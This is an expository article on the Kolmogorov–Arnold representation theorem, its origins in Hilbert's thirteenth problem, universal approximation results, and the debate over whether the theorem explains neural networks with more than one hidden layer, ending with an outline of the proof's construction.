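# The Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem and the dispute over whether it justifies multilayer neural networks

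## Multilayer networks, exact representation and approximation

The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem is a result in mathematical analysis that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1957, building on work he and his student Vladimir Arnold had done shortly before. According to the theorem, every continuous function of several variables can be built from continuous functions of a single variable, using only addition and substitution of one function into another.

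In 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen read Kolmogorov's formula as a description of an artificial neural network, which also builds a function of many variables out of one-variable functions and sums. Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio replied in 1989 that the theorem is irrelevant to networks that learn, and Věra Kůrková defended its relevance in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant* (1991). In *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited*, Schmidt-Hieber (2020) still described a longstanding debate over whether the theorem can explain the use of more than one hidden layer.

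### Functions, units and hidden layers

A function of $n$ variables takes $n$ numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and returns one number. The inputs usually lie between 0 and 1, so they form a point in the unit cube, which is an interval for $n=1$, a square for $n=2$, and an ordinary cube for $n=3$. This restriction is minor because inputs in applications are bounded and can be rescaled.

The function is continuous if small changes in the inputs make only small changes in the output. More exactly, for every tolerance $\varepsilon$ there is a distance $\delta$ such that moving each input by less than $\delta$ moves the output by less than $\varepsilon$. The product $x_1x_2$ is continuous, but a function that equals 0 for $x_1<1/2$ and 1 for $x_1\ge 1/2$ is not, because its output jumps at $x_1=1/2$.

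A unit, or artificial neuron, is a simple function of this kind. In the definition that Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, use, the unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed one-variable function $\sigma$, the activation function, to the total:

$$\sigma(w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n+b).$$

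With weights 2 and −1, bias 0.5 and inputs 0.3 and 0.4, the total is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7 and the output is $\sigma(0.7)$. The early papers mostly use sigmoidal activation functions, which tend to 0 as the total goes to $-\infty$ and to 1 as it goes to $+\infty$. The usual example is $1/(1+e^{-t})$. Many modern networks use the ReLU, $\max(t,0)$, which is zero for negative totals and leaves positive ones unchanged.

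A single unit whose activation function is a step from 0 to 1 divides the square along a straight line and outputs 1 on one side and 0 on the other. It cannot compute "exclusive or", which equals 1 at the corners (0,1) and (1,0) and 0 at the other two, because no straight line separates the two pairs. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) uses this old example to motivate a hidden layer, a layer of units between input and output. Two hidden ReLU units are enough, since $\sigma(x_1+x_2)-2\sigma(x_1+x_2-1)$ has the right value at all four corners.

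In general, a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units computes

$$F(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma(w_{j1}x_1+\dots+w_{jn}x_n+b_j).$$

Each unit sees all the inputs, and the output is a weighted sum of what the units produce. The formula has $m(n+2)$ adjustable numbers, so 100 units on 10 inputs have 1,200. Training changes these numbers and leaves $\sigma$ as it is. With two hidden layers, the outputs of the first become the inputs of the second:

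$$F(x)=\sum_{q=1}^{M} d_q\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{m} c_{qp}\,\sigma(w_{p1}x_1+\dots+w_{pn}x_n+b_p)+e_q\Big).$$

The activation function now appears inside another copy of itself. Mathematicians call a function built by such nesting a superposition, and many names for Kolmogorov's result include the word.

### Counting layers

The papers count layers differently. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (1993), Leshno, Lin and colleagues count the input, the hidden layer and the output, so a network with one hidden layer has three layers. Kůrková counts the same way. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (1989), Hornik, Stinchcombe and White count the hidden layers and the output but not the input. Mukherjee and Talukdar count only the hidden layers, reasoning that these give a network its expressive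 power.

Sources count the layers of Hecht-Nielsen's network differently. Ismailov (2020), in *A Three Layer Neural Network Can Represent Any Multivariate Function*, restates the 1987 theorem with $n$ elements in the input layer, $2n+1$ in the middle and one at the top, which makes one hidden layer. However, the top element applies a different one-variable function to each of the $2n+1$ numbers it receives and then adds the results, whereas an ordinary output unit only takes a weighted sum. If each of those functions is given its own unit, the network has a second hidden layer. Funahashi (1989), in *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, accordingly called the network four-layer, and Schmidt-Hieber also finds two hidden layers in the theorem's formula.

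Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed the Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) in *KAN*. It is a trainable network with a learnable one-variable function on each connection and addition at each unit. They gave the theorem's formula a third name, a 2-layer KAN, because it has two successive layers of such functions.

| Network | Name in the source | What the name counts | Hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
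| Hecht-Nielsen's, as Ismailov restates it | three-layer | input, middle, output | 2 |
| Hecht-Nielsen's, in Funahashi | four-layer | input, two hidden, output | 2 |
| Kůrková's | four-layer | input, two hidden, output | 2 |
| KAN with the theorem's shape, in Liu and colleagues | 2-layer | layers of functions on connections | 2 |
| Standard network in Leshno and colleagues | three layers | input, hidden, output | 1 |

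Depth, from here on, means the number in the last column.

### Exact representation and approximation

A formula represents a function exactly if the two agree at every point of the cube. It approximates the function within $\varepsilon$ if they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every point. The usual measure of the gap between a function $f$ and a network $F$ is the largest-error norm,

$$\|f-F\|_\infty=\max_{x\in[0,1]^n}|f(x)-F(x)|.$$

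Limiting the largest error is stricter than limiting the average error, because a small largest error also keeps the average small, while a network with a small average error can still be far off on some inputs. For example, a network that is wrong by 1 on a thousandth of the interval and right elsewhere has an average error of 0.001 but a largest error of 1. *Kolmogorov's Theorem and Multilayer Neural Networks* (Kůrková, 1992) recommends using the largest error when an application needs the same accuracy for all inputs, and averages when some inputs are more likely or matter more.

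Exact representation and approximation differ even for functions of one variable. The graph of a ReLU network with one input consists of finitely many straight pieces, so no such network equals $x^2$, but one can approximate it closely by joining points on the curve with straight lines. With points at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, the largest error is 0.0025, and doubling the number of pieces divides the error by four.

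Which functions a network can represent exactly depends on its activation function. Two ReLU units represent $|x-1/2|$ exactly, as $\sigma(x-1/2)+\sigma(1/2-x)$. No number of units with the activation function $1/(1+e^{-t})$ can do this. Funahashi explains that every function such a network computes is analytic, meaning that it equals a power series near each point, and an analytic function has no corners. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem gives an exact representation of every continuous function, but only because it allows whatever one-variable functions the formula needs.

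### A ladder of smoothness

Much of the dispute is about how rough those one-variable functions are. Analysts grade roughness by how fast the output can change when the input moves from $x$ to $y$. The properties below run from rough to smooth, and on a closed interval each implies the ones before it.

- **Continuous.** The change in output shrinks to nothing as $x$ and $y$ approach each other, but at no guaranteed speed. An example is $1/(1-\ln x)$ with the value 0 at $x=0$. It leaves zero so steeply that it is already at about 0.07 when $x$ is one millionth.
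- **Hölder continuous.** The change is at most $C|x-y|^{\beta}$ for some constant $C$ and some exponent $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The square root $\sqrt{x}$ satisfies this with $C=1$ and $\beta=1/2$. The logarithmic example fails for every exponent.
- **Lipschitz continuous.** The change is at most $C|x-y|$, so $C$ caps the steepness. The function $|x-1/2|$ qualifies with $C=1$. The square root does not, since its slope grows without limit near 0.
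- **Continuously differentiable.** The function has a slope at every point and the slope itself varies continuously. The function $x^2$ qualifies, with slope $2x$, while $|x-1/2|$ fails at its corner.

For several variables the same bounds apply with $|x-y|$ replaced by the largest difference in any one coordinate.

### One hidden layer is enough

Between 1989 and 1993 several mathematicians proved that one hidden layer suffices for approximation. George Cybenko did so for every continuous sigmoidal activation function. Funahashi's theorem covers activation functions that are continuous, bounded, increasing and not constant, and Hornik, Stinchcombe and White admitted ones with jumps, provided that they never decrease and run from 0 to 1. Hornik (1991) dropped the sigmoidal shape altogether and asked only for a continuous, bounded, nonconstant function. Leshno and colleagues then found the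 exact boundary. For a continuous activation function $\sigma$, their result comes to this:

*For every continuous function $f$ on the closed unit cube and every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a network $F$ with one hidden layer and $\|f-F\|_\infty<\varepsilon$, if and only if $\sigma$ is not a polynomial.*

Such results are called universal approximation theorems. Recent accounts sometimes merge the steps. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, states the theorem with the non-polynomial condition but under Cybenko's name.

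In one variable, step functions are enough to prove a version of the approximation theorem. Mukherjee and Talukdar take a Lipschitz function $f$ with constant $C$ on $[0,1]$, cut the interval into $m$ equal parts, and use $m$ units whose activation function is a step. Each unit switches on at the start of one part and adds the amount by which $f$ has changed since the start of the previous part. The network then equals $f$ at the left end of each part and differs from it by at most $C/m$ before the next step. For $x^2$, where $C=2$, 200 units are enough to keep the error within 0.01. A sigmoidal unit with a very large weight is almost a step, so it can be used instead.

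The proof for several variables uses ridge functions, which are functions of a weighted sum of the inputs. The product $x_1x_2$, for example, equals $\frac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\frac14(x_1-x_2)^2$, a sum of two ridge functions. Every polynomial in $n$ variables can also be written as a sum of ridge functions, and Weierstrass proved that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed cube. The remaining step is to approximate each ridge function by units, which is a one-variable problem. Leshno and colleagues thought this step was easier than writing polynomials as sums of ridge functions.

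Polynomials are the one exception because, if $\sigma$ has degree $k$, every unit computes a polynomial of degree at most $k$, and so does any sum of units. With $\sigma(t)=t^2$, the example in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026), a network with one hidden layer computes only quadratics, however many units it has.

For a smooth $\sigma$ that is not a polynomial, Leshno and colleagues show that combinations of units can approximate every power of $x$. The difference between two units whose weights differ by a tiny amount $h$, divided by $h$, is close to the derivative of $\sigma(wx+b)$ with respect to the weight $w$, which is $x\,\sigma'(wx+b)$. At $w=0$ this is a multiple of $x$. Taking $k$ derivatives gives $x^k$ times the $k$-th derivative of $\sigma$ at $b$, and since $\sigma$ is not a polynomial, some bias $b$ makes that factor nonzero. The network can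 therefore approximate any polynomial and, by Weierstrass's theorem, any continuous function on a closed, bounded interval. If $\sigma$ is not smooth, the proof first averages shifted copies of it to obtain a smooth function.

The bias is essential here. Without it, units with activation function $\sin t$ produce only odd functions, those with $F(-x)=-F(x)$, so no sum of them comes close to $\cos x$ on the interval from −1 to 1.

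None of these results limits the size of the network, and Hornik, Stinchcombe and White state that theirs do not address how many units a given accuracy requires. *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (2026) shows that, for two or more variables, no fixed number of units in a single hidden layer can approximate every continuous function to every accuracy.

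### The cost of many variables

The number of stored values needed to approximate a function can grow exponentially with the number of variables, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. If we divide every axis of the cube into ten equal parts and store the value of a Lipschitz function with constant 1 at the centre of each cell, the stored value is off by at most 0.05 anywhere in its cell. This takes 10 numbers for one variable, 100 for two and $10^{10}$ for ten. Making the error ten times smaller requires 100 parts per axis, which raises the three counts to 100, 10,000 and $10^{20}$.

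Neural networks can also need a number of units that grows exponentially with the number of variables $n$. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe a construction with two hidden layers of ReLU units that follows a grid of cells of side $\delta$ and uses on the order of $(1/\delta)^n$ units. More generally, according to Schmidt-Hieber, standard methods need at least on the order of $m^n$ parameters to approximate Hölder functions with exponent $\beta$ within an error of $m^{-\beta}$. Rougher functions therefore need more parameters for the same error. An error of 0.1 corresponds to $m=10$ for Lipschitz functions ($\beta=1$) and $m=100$ when $\beta=1/2$, so in ten variables the benchmark rises from $10^{10}$ to $10^{20}$ parameters.

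These figures describe the worst function of a given smoothness. Many functions are far easier to approximate, such as the sum of ten inputs, which can be computed without a grid. Andrew Barron proved in 1993 that if a function's high frequencies are weak enough, a network with one hidden layer of about $m$ sigmoidal units can approximate it with an average squared error below a constant divided by $m$, for any number of variables. The constant depends on the function.

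So one hidden layer is always enough for approximation, though it may need an enormous number of units. Funahashi remarked in 1989 that theorists should study whether networks with more hidden layers could reach the same accuracy with fewer units or connections. Two years later Kůrková hoped that further analysis would show whether two hidden layers need fewer units than one. Universal approximation alone gives no reason to add a second layer. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which is some thirty years older, gives an exact formula with two hidden layers and a fixed number of one-variable functions. This raises the question of whether the older theorem explains why networks have more than one hidden layer when one is enough.

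## What Kolmogorov and Arnold proved in 1956 and 1957

The theorem grew out of a question about polynomial equations. In 1900 David Hilbert presented a list of open problems to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris. The thirteenth was to prove that the general equation of degree seven cannot be solved using only functions of two variables.

### Hilbert's thirteenth problem

The problem came from nomography, the craft of solving equations with graphical tables. In his lecture *Mathematical Problems*, Hilbert considered functions formed by substituting functions of two variables into one another a finite number of times. Every rational function belongs to this class, because addition, subtraction, multiplication and division each take two inputs. So does every polynomial root expressible by radicals, because taking a radical requires only one input.

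The general equation of degree seven has seven coefficients once we divide by the leading one, so its root depends on seven variables. A change of unknown brings this number down, as Hilbert explained in *On the Equation of Degree Nine* (1927). We replace $x$ by a polynomial in $x$ with adjustable coefficients, choose these so that the three terms after the leading one vanish, and rescale so that the constant term becomes 1. All of this takes only arithmetic and roots. What remains is

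$$x^7+ax^3+bx^2+cx+1=0,$$

whose root depends on three variables, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The same steps leave one coefficient for degree five and two for degree six, which makes seven the first degree with more than two. Hilbert conjectured that the root is out of reach even if the functions of two variables may be any continuous functions at all.

The conjecture is based on the idea that functions of three variables are more complicated than functions of two. This leads to a more general question that doesn't involve equations, which is whether continuous functions of two variables can produce every continuous function of three.

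### Three papers in two years

Kolmogorov and Arnold answered the general question in steps, and the titles of their papers show what each step achieved. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Stability for Discontinuous Functions* (Dzhenzher, 2026) lists these titles in full.

In 1956 Kolmogorov proved that continuous functions of any number of variables can be represented as superpositions of continuous functions of three variables. Arnold, then nineteen, reduced the three variables to two in *On functions of three variables* (1957). Together these results refuted Hilbert's conjecture for continuous functions.

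Later that year, in the same volume of the journal, Kolmogorov showed that continuous functions of one variable and addition are enough to represent any continuous function of several variables. Addition is itself a function of two variables, and the formula needs at least one such function because, as Hilbert pointed out in 1927, substituting functions of one variable into one another gives only functions of one variable.

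Authors often date the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem to 1956, but the formula with one-variable functions comes from Kolmogorov's 1957 paper, the last of these. That paper also tends to get credit for resolving Hilbert's problem, although Arnold's paper had already done so. For example, Ismayilova and Ismailov (2023), in *On the Kolmogorov neural networks*, credit the refutation of Hilbert's conjecture to Kolmogorov's 1957 theorem.

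### The algebraic question is still open

Hilbert's problem can also be read as asking whether algebraic functions of two variables, or even of one, are enough to solve the equation of degree seven. An algebraic function is one that solves a polynomial equation whose coefficients are polynomials in the inputs, such as $\sqrt{x+y}$. The theorem of 1957 does not settle this question, because the continuous functions it supplies need not be algebraic. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hilbert problems* treats the thirteenth problem as a mixture of two, an algebraic problem that remains unsolved and a superposition problem for continuous functions.

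Algebraists call the smallest number of variables that suffices for a given degree the resolvent degree. It is 1 for every degree up to five. For degree seven it is at most 3, by the reduction above, and Hilbert's problem in this reading is to show that it is exactly 3. Edens and Reichstein (2025), in *Hilbert’s 13th problem in prime characteristic*, report that this is still open over the complex numbers and that nobody knows whether the resolvent degree exceeds 1 for any degree. Sutherland (2021), in *Upper Bounds on Resolvent Degree and Its Growth Rate*, also says that it might be 1 for every degree. Edens and Reichstein found that Hilbert's value can fail in number systems of positive characteristic, where adding 1 to itself a certain number of times gives 0, but this does not settle the original case.

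The Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (June 2026) lists Hilbert's thirteenth problem as resolved for some cases. Kolmogorov and Arnold resolved the continuous case, which is the only one that bears on neural networks.

### The formula

The theorem of 1957 reads as follows.

*For every $n\ge 2$ there are continuous functions $\varphi_{qp}$ on $[0,1]$, with $q=1,\dots,2n+1$ and $p=1,\dots,n$, such that for every continuous function $f$ on the unit cube there are continuous one-variable functions $\Phi_1,\dots,\Phi_{2n+1}$ with*

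$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{q=1}^{2n+1}\Phi_q\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{n}\varphi_{qp}(x_p)\Big)$$

*at every point of the cube.*

The $\varphi_{qp}$ are the inner functions and the $\Phi_q$ the outer functions. For two variables the formula has five terms:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\Phi_1(z_1)+\Phi_2(z_2)+\dots+\Phi_5(z_5),\qquad z_q=\varphi_{q1}(x_1)+\varphi_{q2}(x_2).$$

That makes ten inner functions, five outer functions and nine additions. In general there are $n(2n+1)$ inner and $2n+1$ outer functions, so ten variables require 210 and 21 respectively. These counts are far smaller than the $10^{10}$ cells in the previous section's grids, but they are counts of functions, and a single continuous function can hold an unlimited amount of information.

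The same inner functions work for every $f$, and only the outer functions depend on $f$. For example, $x_1x_2$ and $\sin(x_1+7x_2)$ share the same ten inner functions and differ only in the five outer ones. The theorem would be much weaker if it let the inner functions depend on $f$.

It follows that no two points of the cube can give the same values for all the inner sums $z_1,\dots,z_{2n+1}$. If two points did, the right-hand side would be equal at both whatever the outer functions were, yet some continuous $f$ takes different values there.

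### Why algebraic tricks do not prove it

For some functions a formula of this shape is easy to find. Two for the product are

$$xy=\exp(\log x+\log y)\quad (x,y>0),\qquad 2xy=(x+y)^2-x^2-y^2.$$

The logarithmic formula has a single outer function, the exponential, but it is undefined when an input is 0, so it does not cover the closed square. The formula with squares works everywhere. In 1927 Hilbert used a closely related formula, together with $u/v=u\cdot(1/v)$, to reduce all four operations of arithmetic to addition and functions of one variable.

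Every polynomial can therefore be built in this way, but Weierstrass's theorem does not give an exact formula for every continuous function. Reducing the error generally requires a polynomial of higher degree with more terms, so for most continuous functions the process never produces a finite exact formula.

These tricks also choose the inner functions to suit the target. The squares use the inner sums $x+y$, $x$ and $y$. If we keep those and vary the outer functions, we get exactly the functions of the form $g_1(x+y)+g_2(x)+g_3(y)$, and every one of them satisfies

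$$f(0,\tfrac12)+f(\tfrac12,1)+f(1,0)=f(\tfrac12,0)+f(0,1)+f(1,\tfrac12).$$

This is because the three points on the left have the same values of $x$ (0, ½ and 1) as the three on the right, and the same values of $y$ and $x+y$. The product $xy$ passes this test, with ½ on each side. The function $x^2y$ gives ¼ on the left and ½ on the right, so no choice of $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ represents it.

Ismailov calls such a pattern of points a closed path. Inner functions that work for every continuous $f$ cannot have closed paths, and Ismayilova and Ismailov give a short proof. If there were a closed path, every continuous function would have to satisfy its equation. But some continuous function equals 1 at the points on one side and −1 at the points on the other, which violates the equation. Linear inner functions always have closed paths, however many weighted sums of the inputs we take, so the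 theorem's inner functions must be more complicated than weighted sums. Kolmogorov constructed them by cutting the cube into several overlapping systems of small blocks.

Smooth functions of any kind run into a similar limit. Hilbert's 1927 paper cites a result of Alexander Ostrowski, by which the function

$$\zeta(u,v)=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{u^k}{k^v}$$

is not a combination of analytic functions of one variable and algebraic functions of any number of variables. Yet it is continuous for $u$ between 0 and ½ and $v$ between 0 and 1, so the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem applies to it there. At least one of the one-variable functions in the resulting formula is therefore not analytic. The same distinction explains a remark in the 1900 lecture that otherwise contradicts Arnold. Hilbert reported a rigorous proof that some analytic functions of three variables are not finite chains of functions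 of two, which can only be right if the functions of two variables must be analytic as well.

### Fewer functions

Later mathematicians reduced the number of different functions in the formula. George Lorentz showed in 1962 that one outer function $\Phi$ can replace all $2n+1$. Ismayilova and Ismailov give a simple version for two variables, in which each of the five inner sums takes values between 0 and 4. Adding 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 to these sums separates their ranges into $[0,4]$, $[5,9]$ and so on up to $[20,24]$. A single function can then match a shifted copy of $\Phi_1$ on the first interval, of $\Phi_2$ on the second, and so on, with any continuous link across the gaps. This mostly rearranges the formula, since the new function contains the five old ones side by side.

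David Sprecher changed the inner functions further. In one form, he replaced $\varphi_{qp}(x_p)$ with $\lambda_p\varphi_q(x_p)$, where the $\lambda_p$ are fixed numbers, so only $2n+1$ different inner functions are needed. Dzhenzher's statement of the theorem allows any $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ that are rationally independent, which means that a sum of whole-number multiples of them is zero only if every multiple is zero. Square roots of different primes are the usual choice.

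In another form there is just one inner function, an increasing function $\varphi$, and the formula uses scaled and shifted copies of it. With two variables and Sprecher's constants rounded, it is

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\sum_{q=0}^{4}\Phi_q\big(\varphi(x_1+\tfrac{q}{30})+0.1713\,\varphi(x_2+\tfrac{q}{30})\big).$$

Ismayilova and Ismailov combine this with a single outer function. Two functions of one variable are then enough to represent any continuous $f$, and one of them is the same for every $f$.

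| Version, for two variables | Different inner functions | Different outer functions |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov, 1957 | 10 | 5 |
| Lorentz | 10 | 1 |
| Dzhenzher's statement | 5 | 1 |
| Sprecher, shifted copies | 1 | 5 |
| Ismayilova and Ismailov | 1 | 1 |

The outer sum has five terms in every row. Yaki Sternfeld proved in 1985 that the minimum number of terms is $2n+1$ for every $n\ge2$, which is five when $n=2$. This holds even if the inner sums can be any continuous functions of all the inputs, so no four continuous functions on the square can replace the five sums $z_1,\dots,z_5$. The minimum applies when the same inner functions must work for every $f$, though individual functions may need fewer terms, as the product does.

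### More freedom in the inner functions and the inputs

Jean-Pierre Kahane showed in 1975 that almost every choice of increasing continuous functions works as the inner functions. "Almost every" here has the topological meaning that the choices that fail form a meagre set, so an arbitrarily small change can turn any of them into one that works. The functions one would naturally write down may still fail, as all linear ones do.

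Each input $x_p$ produces a list of $2n+1$ inner values, and we can distort the space of such lists by any continuous map with a continuous inverse. Dzhenzher and Michael Freedman found that, for any countable collection of these distortions chosen in advance, there are inner functions that still work after each one. Dzhenzher's 2026 paper extends this result to discontinuous $f$ and presents it as a guarantee of robustness for KANs. That claim seems too strong for a trained network, because the outer function has to be chosen again after each distortion.

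In 1965 Phillip Ostrand extended the theorem from numerical inputs to inputs from compact metric spaces of finite dimension, which include circles, spheres and all closed, bounded sets in ordinary space. The number of outer functions is still $2n+1$, where $n$ is now the sum of the dimensions. For a function of one point on a sphere and one point on a circle, $n=2+1=3$, so there are seven outer functions. Ismailov (2026), in *Universality of shallow and deep neural networks on non-Euclidean spaces*, uses Ostrand's theorem to bound the width of deep networks with inputs from such spaces.

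### Discontinuous functions and open domains

Ismailov (2024), in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature*, corrects two overly broad versions of the theorem that appear in many neural network papers.

Kolmogorov's theorem covers only continuous functions of several variables. When Liu and colleagues introduced KANs, they wrote that in a sense "the only true multivariate function is addition", on the grounds that every other function can be written using one-variable functions and sums. That claim is broader than the theorem, since even division is not continuous where the denominator reaches zero.

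The broader statement nevertheless follows from a more recent theorem, which Ismailov proved in *A Three Layer Neural Network Can Represent Any Multivariate Function* and which Ismayilova and Ismailov then sharpened to a single outer function. The inner functions are the same continuous ones as before. If $f$ is discontinuous, the outer function must be too, because sums and superpositions of continuous functions are continuous. If $f$ is unbounded, so is the outer function.

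The proof for arbitrary $f$ again uses closed paths. It treats the values of the outer function as unknowns. Each point $x$ of the cube then gives one linear equation, in which the unknown values at its $2n+1$ inner sums must add up to $f(x)$. Equations could conflict only if some combination of their left-hand sides cancelled, and such a combination would be a closed path. There are no closed paths, so the equations have a solution whatever values $f$ takes. Because there are infinitely many equations, this last step needs Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice. The proof therefore shows that an outer function exists but does not give a way to find it, as Dzhenzher points out for a very similar argument.

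The theorem of 1957 holds for continuous functions on sets that are both closed and bounded. The other misstatement omits the requirement that the set be closed. To represent a continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded set $K$, we enclose $K$ in a closed cube and use Tietze's extension theorem to extend $f$ to a continuous function on the whole cube. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem gives a formula for the extension, and the same formula represents $f$ on $K$.

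The extension can fail on a domain that is not closed. The function $1/(x_1x_2x_3)$ is continuous on the open cube, where all three inputs lie strictly between 0 and 1. It grows without limit as any input approaches 0, so no continuous function on the closed cube agrees with it, and Kolmogorov's theorem does not apply. The theorem for arbitrary functions still applies if we give the function any values on the faces of the cube, such as 0, but the outer function is then unbounded and cannot be continuous.

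## How the inner and outer functions are built

*On the representation of continuous functions of many variables by superposition* (Kolmogorov, 1957) proved the theorem in four pages. In outline, the inner functions cut the cube into small boxes and send each box to its own place on the number line. The outer functions then take suitable values at those places.

Two variables are enough to show every step. Dzhenzher and Skopenkov (2021), in *A Structured Proof of Kolmogorov's Superposition Theorem*, work out this case in full with five inner functions, each applied to both inputs, and the weights 1 and $\sqrt2$:

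$$f(x_1,x_2)=\sum_{q=1}^{5}\Phi_q(z_q),\qquad z_q=\varphi_q(x_1)+\sqrt2\,\varphi_q(x_2).$$

They also merge the five outer functions into one, which the account below leaves aside.

### Staircases and boxes

Each inner function starts out as a staircase, a continuous function that is flat on many short intervals, called steps, and rises steeply in the gaps between them. For example, a staircase $\varphi$ with three steps can equal 0 on $[0,0.2]$, ½ on $[0.3,0.7]$ and 1 on $[0.8,1]$, and rise linearly with slope 5 in the two gaps.

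If we apply this staircase to both inputs, the points whose coordinates both lie on steps form nine boxes. The largest is the middle square, where both inputs are between 0.3 and 0.7. The boxes cover 64% of the unit square, and the rest consists of strips where at least one coordinate lies in a gap. According to Actor and Knepley's *An Algorithm for Computing Lipschitz Inner Functions in Kolmogorov's Superposition Theorem* (2017), Arnold called such a system a town because it looks like city blocks separated by roads.

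The inner sum $z=\varphi(x_1)+\sqrt2\,\varphi(x_2)$ is constant on each box, with these values:

| | $x_1$ in $[0,0.2]$ | $x_1$ in $[0.3,0.7]$ | $x_1$ in $[0.8,1]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ in $[0.8,1]$ | 1.414 | 1.914 | 2.414 |
| $x_2$ in $[0.3,0.7]$ | 0.707 | 1.207 | 1.707 |
| $x_2$ in $[0,0.2]$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

All nine numbers are different, so $z$ identifies the box. Equal weights would fail, since $\varphi(x_1)+\varphi(x_2)$ takes only five different values on the nine boxes.

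The weight $\sqrt2$ works for any number of steps, as long as their heights are different rational numbers. Suppose two boxes had the same value, $a+\sqrt2\,b=a'+\sqrt2\,b'$. Then $a-a'=\sqrt2\,(b'-b)$. The left side is rational, and the right side is irrational unless $b=b'$. So $b=b'$ and $a=a'$, and the two boxes are the same. For more variables the weights must be rationally independent, and Morris (2020), in *Hilbert 13*, suggests, for example, powers of $\pi$.

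Dzhenzher (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold against bounded translations*, keeps the boxes apart without irrational weights by spacing the step heights like the digits of a number. In the example, heights of 0, 1 and 2 for $x_1$ and 0, 3 and 6 for $x_2$ would give nine different sums, the whole numbers from 0 to 8.

The steps don't have to be flat either. If $\varphi$ rises slightly along each step, each box maps to a short interval instead of a single point. The closest values in the table are 0.207 apart. A rise of at most 0.08 per step spreads each box over an interval of length at most $0.08\,(1+\sqrt2)\approx0.193$, so the nine intervals are still disjoint. The later refinement of the staircases depends on this tolerance.

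### The outer function and the trouble with gaps

We can now choose an outer function $\Phi$ that maps each of the nine values of $z$ to the value of $f$ at the centre of the corresponding box. Between these nine points, $\Phi$ can interpolate linearly. Kůrková notes that the proof requires specific values only on finitely many intervals, and that elsewhere the functions can be anything that does not grow too large.

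Inside small boxes, $\Phi(z)$ is then close to $f$. For the product $x_1x_2$, the error in a box of side $s$ is at most $s$, so boxes of side 0.01 keep the error within 0.01.

In the gaps, however, the approximation can be badly wrong. Suppose that $x_2=0.1$ and $x_1$ moves from 0.7 to 0.8, across a gap. The inner sum moves from 0.5 to 1 and passes through 0.707, the value of a box at the left edge of the square. At that point $\Phi$ takes the value that $f$ has in that distant box, which may be unrelated to $f$ near the gap.

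Narrowing the gaps shrinks the affected region but does not reduce the largest error, because $z$ still runs through the same values, only faster. A single staircase with very small steps and very narrow gaps would therefore be enough to make the average error small, but reducing the largest error requires a different approach.

### Five shifted systems

The remedy is to use five staircases with their gaps in different places. Morris illustrates this with gaps of width 0.1:

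| System | Gaps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.1 and 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.9 to 1 |

System 3 is the staircase from the example. Each number lies in a gap of at most one system, so a point's two coordinates can rule out at most two of the five systems. Every point therefore lies in a box of at least three systems. For example, the point (0.25, 0.62) has its first coordinate in a gap of system 3 and its second in a gap of system 2, so it lies in boxes of systems 1, 4 and 5.

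Since at least three systems are reliable at every point, we set each outer function to one third of the value of $f$ in each box. If $f$ equals 0.6 at (0.25, 0.62), systems 1, 4 and 5 contribute about 0.2 each, for a total of about 0.6. The contributions of systems 2 and 3 are unknown, but neither can exceed a third of $\|f\|_\infty$, the largest absolute value of $f$, so together they add an error of at most two thirds of $\|f\|_\infty$. The same bound holds at points that lie in boxes of four or five systems, where the surplus terms cause the error.

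This is a poor approximation. Its error is only about a third smaller than $\|f\|_\infty$, the error from using the constant 0. That reduction is still enough to prove the theorem, because we can repeat the procedure on the remaining error.

### Why there are 2n+1 terms

The same count works for $n$ variables and $m$ systems. We make the gaps one unit wide and the steps $m-1$ units wide, and shift each system by one unit from the previous one. Each coordinate then lies in a gap of at most one system, so a point misses the boxes of at most $n$ systems and lies in a box of at least $m-n$. Kůrková points out that some points do miss $n$ systems, because each coordinate falls in a gap of a different system.

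Each outer function therefore takes $1/(m-n)$ of the value of $f$. At any point, $m-n$ reliable terms add up to approximately $f$, and each of the other $n$ terms is at most $\|f\|_\infty/(m-n)$ in size. This gives

$$\Big|f(x)-\sum_{q=1}^{m}\Phi_q(z_q)\Big|\le\varepsilon+\frac{n}{m-n}\,\|f\|_\infty,$$

where $\varepsilon$ bounds how much $f$ varies within a box and can be as small as we like. One round reduces the error only if $n/(m-n)$ is below 1. This means that $m-n$ must exceed $n$, so the smallest possible $m$ is $2n+1$. In other words, the reliable terms must outnumber the unreliable ones at every point.

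For two variables the figures, leaving out $\varepsilon$, are as follows.

| Systems $m$ | Reliable at each point, at least | Error left after one round, at most | Rounds until under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 200% | no progress |
| 4 | 2 | 100% | no progress |
| 5 | 3 | 67% | 12 |
| 6 | 4 | 50% | 7 |
| 10 | 8 | 25% | 4 |
| 203 | 201 | just under 1% | 1 |

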